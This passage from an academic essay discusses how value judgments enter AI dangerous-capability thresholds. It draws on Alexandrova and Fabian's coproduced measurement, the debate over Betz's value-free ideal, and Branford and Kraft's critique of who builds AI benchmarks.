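People who disagree about how many deaths count as severe, or whether disability counts, can all accept that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. The verdict changes only if economic damage counts, because the model is much better at helping novices plan attacks on crops. So the only question about "severe" that the evaluators need to settle is whether an attack that ruins harvests but kills almost nobody is severe enough to require stronger safeguards.

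The five-point requirement needs the same check. The model would have crossed the threshold under all six definitions if the requirement were three points, and under none if it were nine. In either case, the disagreement about crops would not affect the result.

Nobody can test every definition, so this check has the same weakness that Alexandrova identified in Nagel's approach. An evaluator who wanted a reassuring verdict could publish only the first four rows and call the result robust. The evaluator should therefore include any definition that people in the dispute hold, even if it is inconvenient.

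Under the third rule, the evaluators would take the question about crops to the people concerned. For well-being, Alexandrova suggests including scholars, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it, and a representative sample of the people the policies will affect. The group would hear the arguments for each option and try to agree. She admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work.

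Her model is a consultation by Britain's Office for National Statistics between 2010 and 2012, which asked the public whether its proposed measures of well-being were complete and well balanced. The office settled the experts' disputes largely by including as many items as it practically could. That is a sensible compromise for a set of statistics, but with a danger threshold it would give the most cautious side what it wanted, because each additional kind of harm makes the threshold easier to cross.

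### Defining "thriving" with a charity

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, go further and recommend coproduction, in which researchers define and measure a thick concept together with the people who have a stake in it. They say researchers could instead treat the word as a technical term and ignore its evaluative side, which may be fine for highly theoretical work, or make the value judgment themselves, which may be fine if the result is the same under any definition. But they think neither alternative is usually good enough when the research will soon affect people's lives.

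They tried coproduction with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that gives emergency grants and helps people apply for benefits. The charity wanted to know whether its work helped people thrive, so it needed an account of what thriving means for someone in financial hardship. First, 1,550 of the charity's users described in a survey what thriving meant to them and what others misunderstood about it.

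A working group then represented three kinds of expertise equally: people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, the charity's employees, and academics. Members conducted 23 interviews with people from the other groups. The academics identified the main themes, and the rest of the group compared these with their own experience and with what the charity could use in practice. Once they agreed on a theory of thriving, they took it to the charity's board and to a workshop with 12 more people who had experienced hardship, and finally to the users in another survey. The project paid its partners the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors.

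The workshop mainly changed the theory's wording. More importantly, the team changed its plan for measuring the theory after realising that no single measure would suit all the charity's activities. Turn2us had also found existing academic measures unsuitable, because some questionnaires were too burdensome for people desperate for money and questions about subjective well-being barely registered the effects of the charity's help.

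When Alexandrova and Fabian wrote their article, the group had agreed on an account of thriving and had some possible survey questions, but no validated scale. Their project is good evidence that people with very different knowledge can agree on what a thick word should cover, but much weaker evidence that they can turn their agreement into a number, which setting a danger threshold would also require.

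### Tests that need secrecy

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to open to the public. Published questions could help attackers or end up in a model's training data, and few people can judge whether a plan for growing a virus would work. But Alexandrova and Fabian divide measurement into stages, and they expect ordinary people to have a lot to offer in deciding what a concept covers and usually less in constructing a scale.

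They could help decide, for example, whether ruined harvests count as severe harm, which requires no secret information and very little knowledge of biology. A company could show the table above to farmers, doctors and randomly chosen citizens without showing them any of the plans.

Specialists would still have to grade the plans, and grading can involve value judgments too. A few outsiders who had passed security checks could sit with them and ask at each step whether the specialists were estimating what an attack would do or deciding how bad that would be. The outsiders wouldn't need to check the virology.

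The equality that Alexandrova and Fabian consider essential would be harder to preserve. Turn2us's users knew more than anyone else about living with too little money, but people who can't see the evidence about a weapon must rely on specialists to tell them the options, and a specialist could influence the answer by leaving one out. An epidemic could also affect almost anyone, and Alexandrova and Fabian concede that coproduction may not suit a very large and diverse population. They warn that participation can become box-ticking or public relations. That risk seems especially high if a company chooses both the participants and the question.

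### The case for hedged facts

Some philosophers think experts should avoid such value judgments altogether. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should choose society's goals. If experts put their own moral views into the findings those institutions use, a handful of experts will be choosing some of those goals. Private individuals who rely on science would also be acting on someone else's morality without knowing it. *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright 2017) attributes a related argument to W. E. B. Du Bois, who also defended value-free science on the basis of science's role in a democracy.

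Betz recommends that experts hedge a finding enough that the evidence fully supports it. Besides giving a range, they can call an outcome possible or unlikely, or make their claim conditional on an assumption without endorsing it. In the invented trial, they could report that the model crosses the threshold if $10 billion in damage counts as severe, but not if only deaths and disabilities count.

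Betz and Alexandrova could therefore publish the same table. Betz would then leave the choice of a row to political institutions, whereas Alexandrova would let scientists help choose it and state unconditionally whether the model is dangerous.

Douglas objects, much as Rudner did, that hedged claims can be mistaken too, and that treating the remaining chance of error as too small to matter is a moral judgment. Betz answers that some hedged claims are beyond reasonable doubt, and that doubting them is excessive scepticism, like doubting that the external world exists. This answer is convincing for very weak claims, such as that the model might help some novices. But a claim that weak may be of little use to an official who has to decide this week whether to allow a release.

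Betz's main example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which instructs its authors to make a less precise statement when the evidence won't support a more precise one. John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, replies that even the panel has to "translate" claims. The same problem arises for AI, where someone explaining a technical result to ministers may have to choose between wording that could alarm them too much and wording that could alarm them too little.

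Critics also worry about manipulation. Sikorski (2024) argues in *Values, Bias and Replicability* that anyone who lets values influence the acceptance of hypotheses must also accept as legitimate some of the practices behind the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the studies. These practices include bias in favour of whoever funded the research. Douglas's requirement of detachment partly answers this worry, because it forbids treating a sponsor's wishes as evidence. Fixing the definition before the trial also helps, but even with both safeguards, a company could still choose a convenient definition at the start.

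But the value-free ideal doesn't prevent manipulation either. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that a party with money and connections can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make a reasonable technical case for the conclusion it wants. A company that disliked the last two rows of the table could hire someone to dispute the statistics instead of admitting that it doesn't care about crops. If the company had to state its values, critics would at least know what to object to.

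Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, thinks that people who welcome values in science have never properly answered the worry about losing public trust, and wants to minimise the influence of values without trying to exclude it. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that trust in science depends on many things, and that scientists might also lose it by refusing to deal with concepts that matter to the public. Both effects are plausible, and only evidence about how people react could show which is larger.

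Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes a compromise in which scientists use society's values but identify them as separate premises or as commissions. This would suit danger thresholds fairly well. A legislature could define severe harm, and an evaluator could report that a model is dangerous by that definition. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, thinks the traditional ideal is very hard to maintain but allows that a different version might be defensible. Carrier's could be one, since it keeps experts from choosing society's goals while letting them answer the question officials asked.

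### Who builds the benchmarks

Carrier's proposal depends on society doing the commissioning, but at present AI companies do much of it. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that prominent AI benchmarks reflect the power of well-funded laboratories and help them to keep it. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five "faces" of oppression, and find four of them in benchmarking:

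- **Exploitation:** researchers everywhere work to raise a few scores, and the companies that can turn high scores into products and prestige take most of the benefit.
- **Marginalisation:** people without huge computing budgets, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition.
- **Powerlessness:** users and even skilled researchers have to accept standards that they can't change.
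- **Cultural imperialism:** the outlook of a few mostly Western institutions passes for a universal standard.

Branford and Kraft don't think most researchers intend any of this. They call it an avoidable structural injustice because it arises largely from ordinary, well-meant behaviour but continues partly because powerful companies that could change the system don't.

One of Branford and Kraft's examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research non-profit Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. The two organisations kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That goes too far, because a conflict of interest is a good reason to check a score but doesn't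 show that the score is wrong. Someone could check it by giving the model new problems that OpenAI had never seen.

They also urge scepticism about claims that AI reasons at or near a human level, because the people making those claims profit from them. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on who profits from it, so AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics are the kind of independent evidence that Douglas describes. These solutions support what the benchmarks had indicated about AI's mathematical ability.

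Much of the argument concerns who can take part in research and who gains from it, which doesn't affect whether a score is accurate, but the complaint about cultural bias does concern accuracy. If most questions in a test of world knowledge are about Western countries, a high score doesn't show that a model knows about the world as a whole. Evaluators could add questions about other places or relabel the test. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) suggests a broader remedy for tests of a model's values, which is to report the whole distribution of its answers instead of a single verdict on how it ought to behave.

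The argument about power applies even more clearly to danger thresholds. A company may choose which harms count, write the test, grade the answers and decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Even if every grader agreed and every replication succeeded, the people at risk would still have had no say in what counts as danger.

Branford and Kraft want regulators to create places where people can challenge such decisions. They are wary of existing public exercises, such as websites where anyone can vote on which chatbot gave the better answer, because companies can use the votes to improve their products while the voters have no influence over the questions. By that standard, asking farmers about crop losses would be worthwhile only if their answer could change the threshold.
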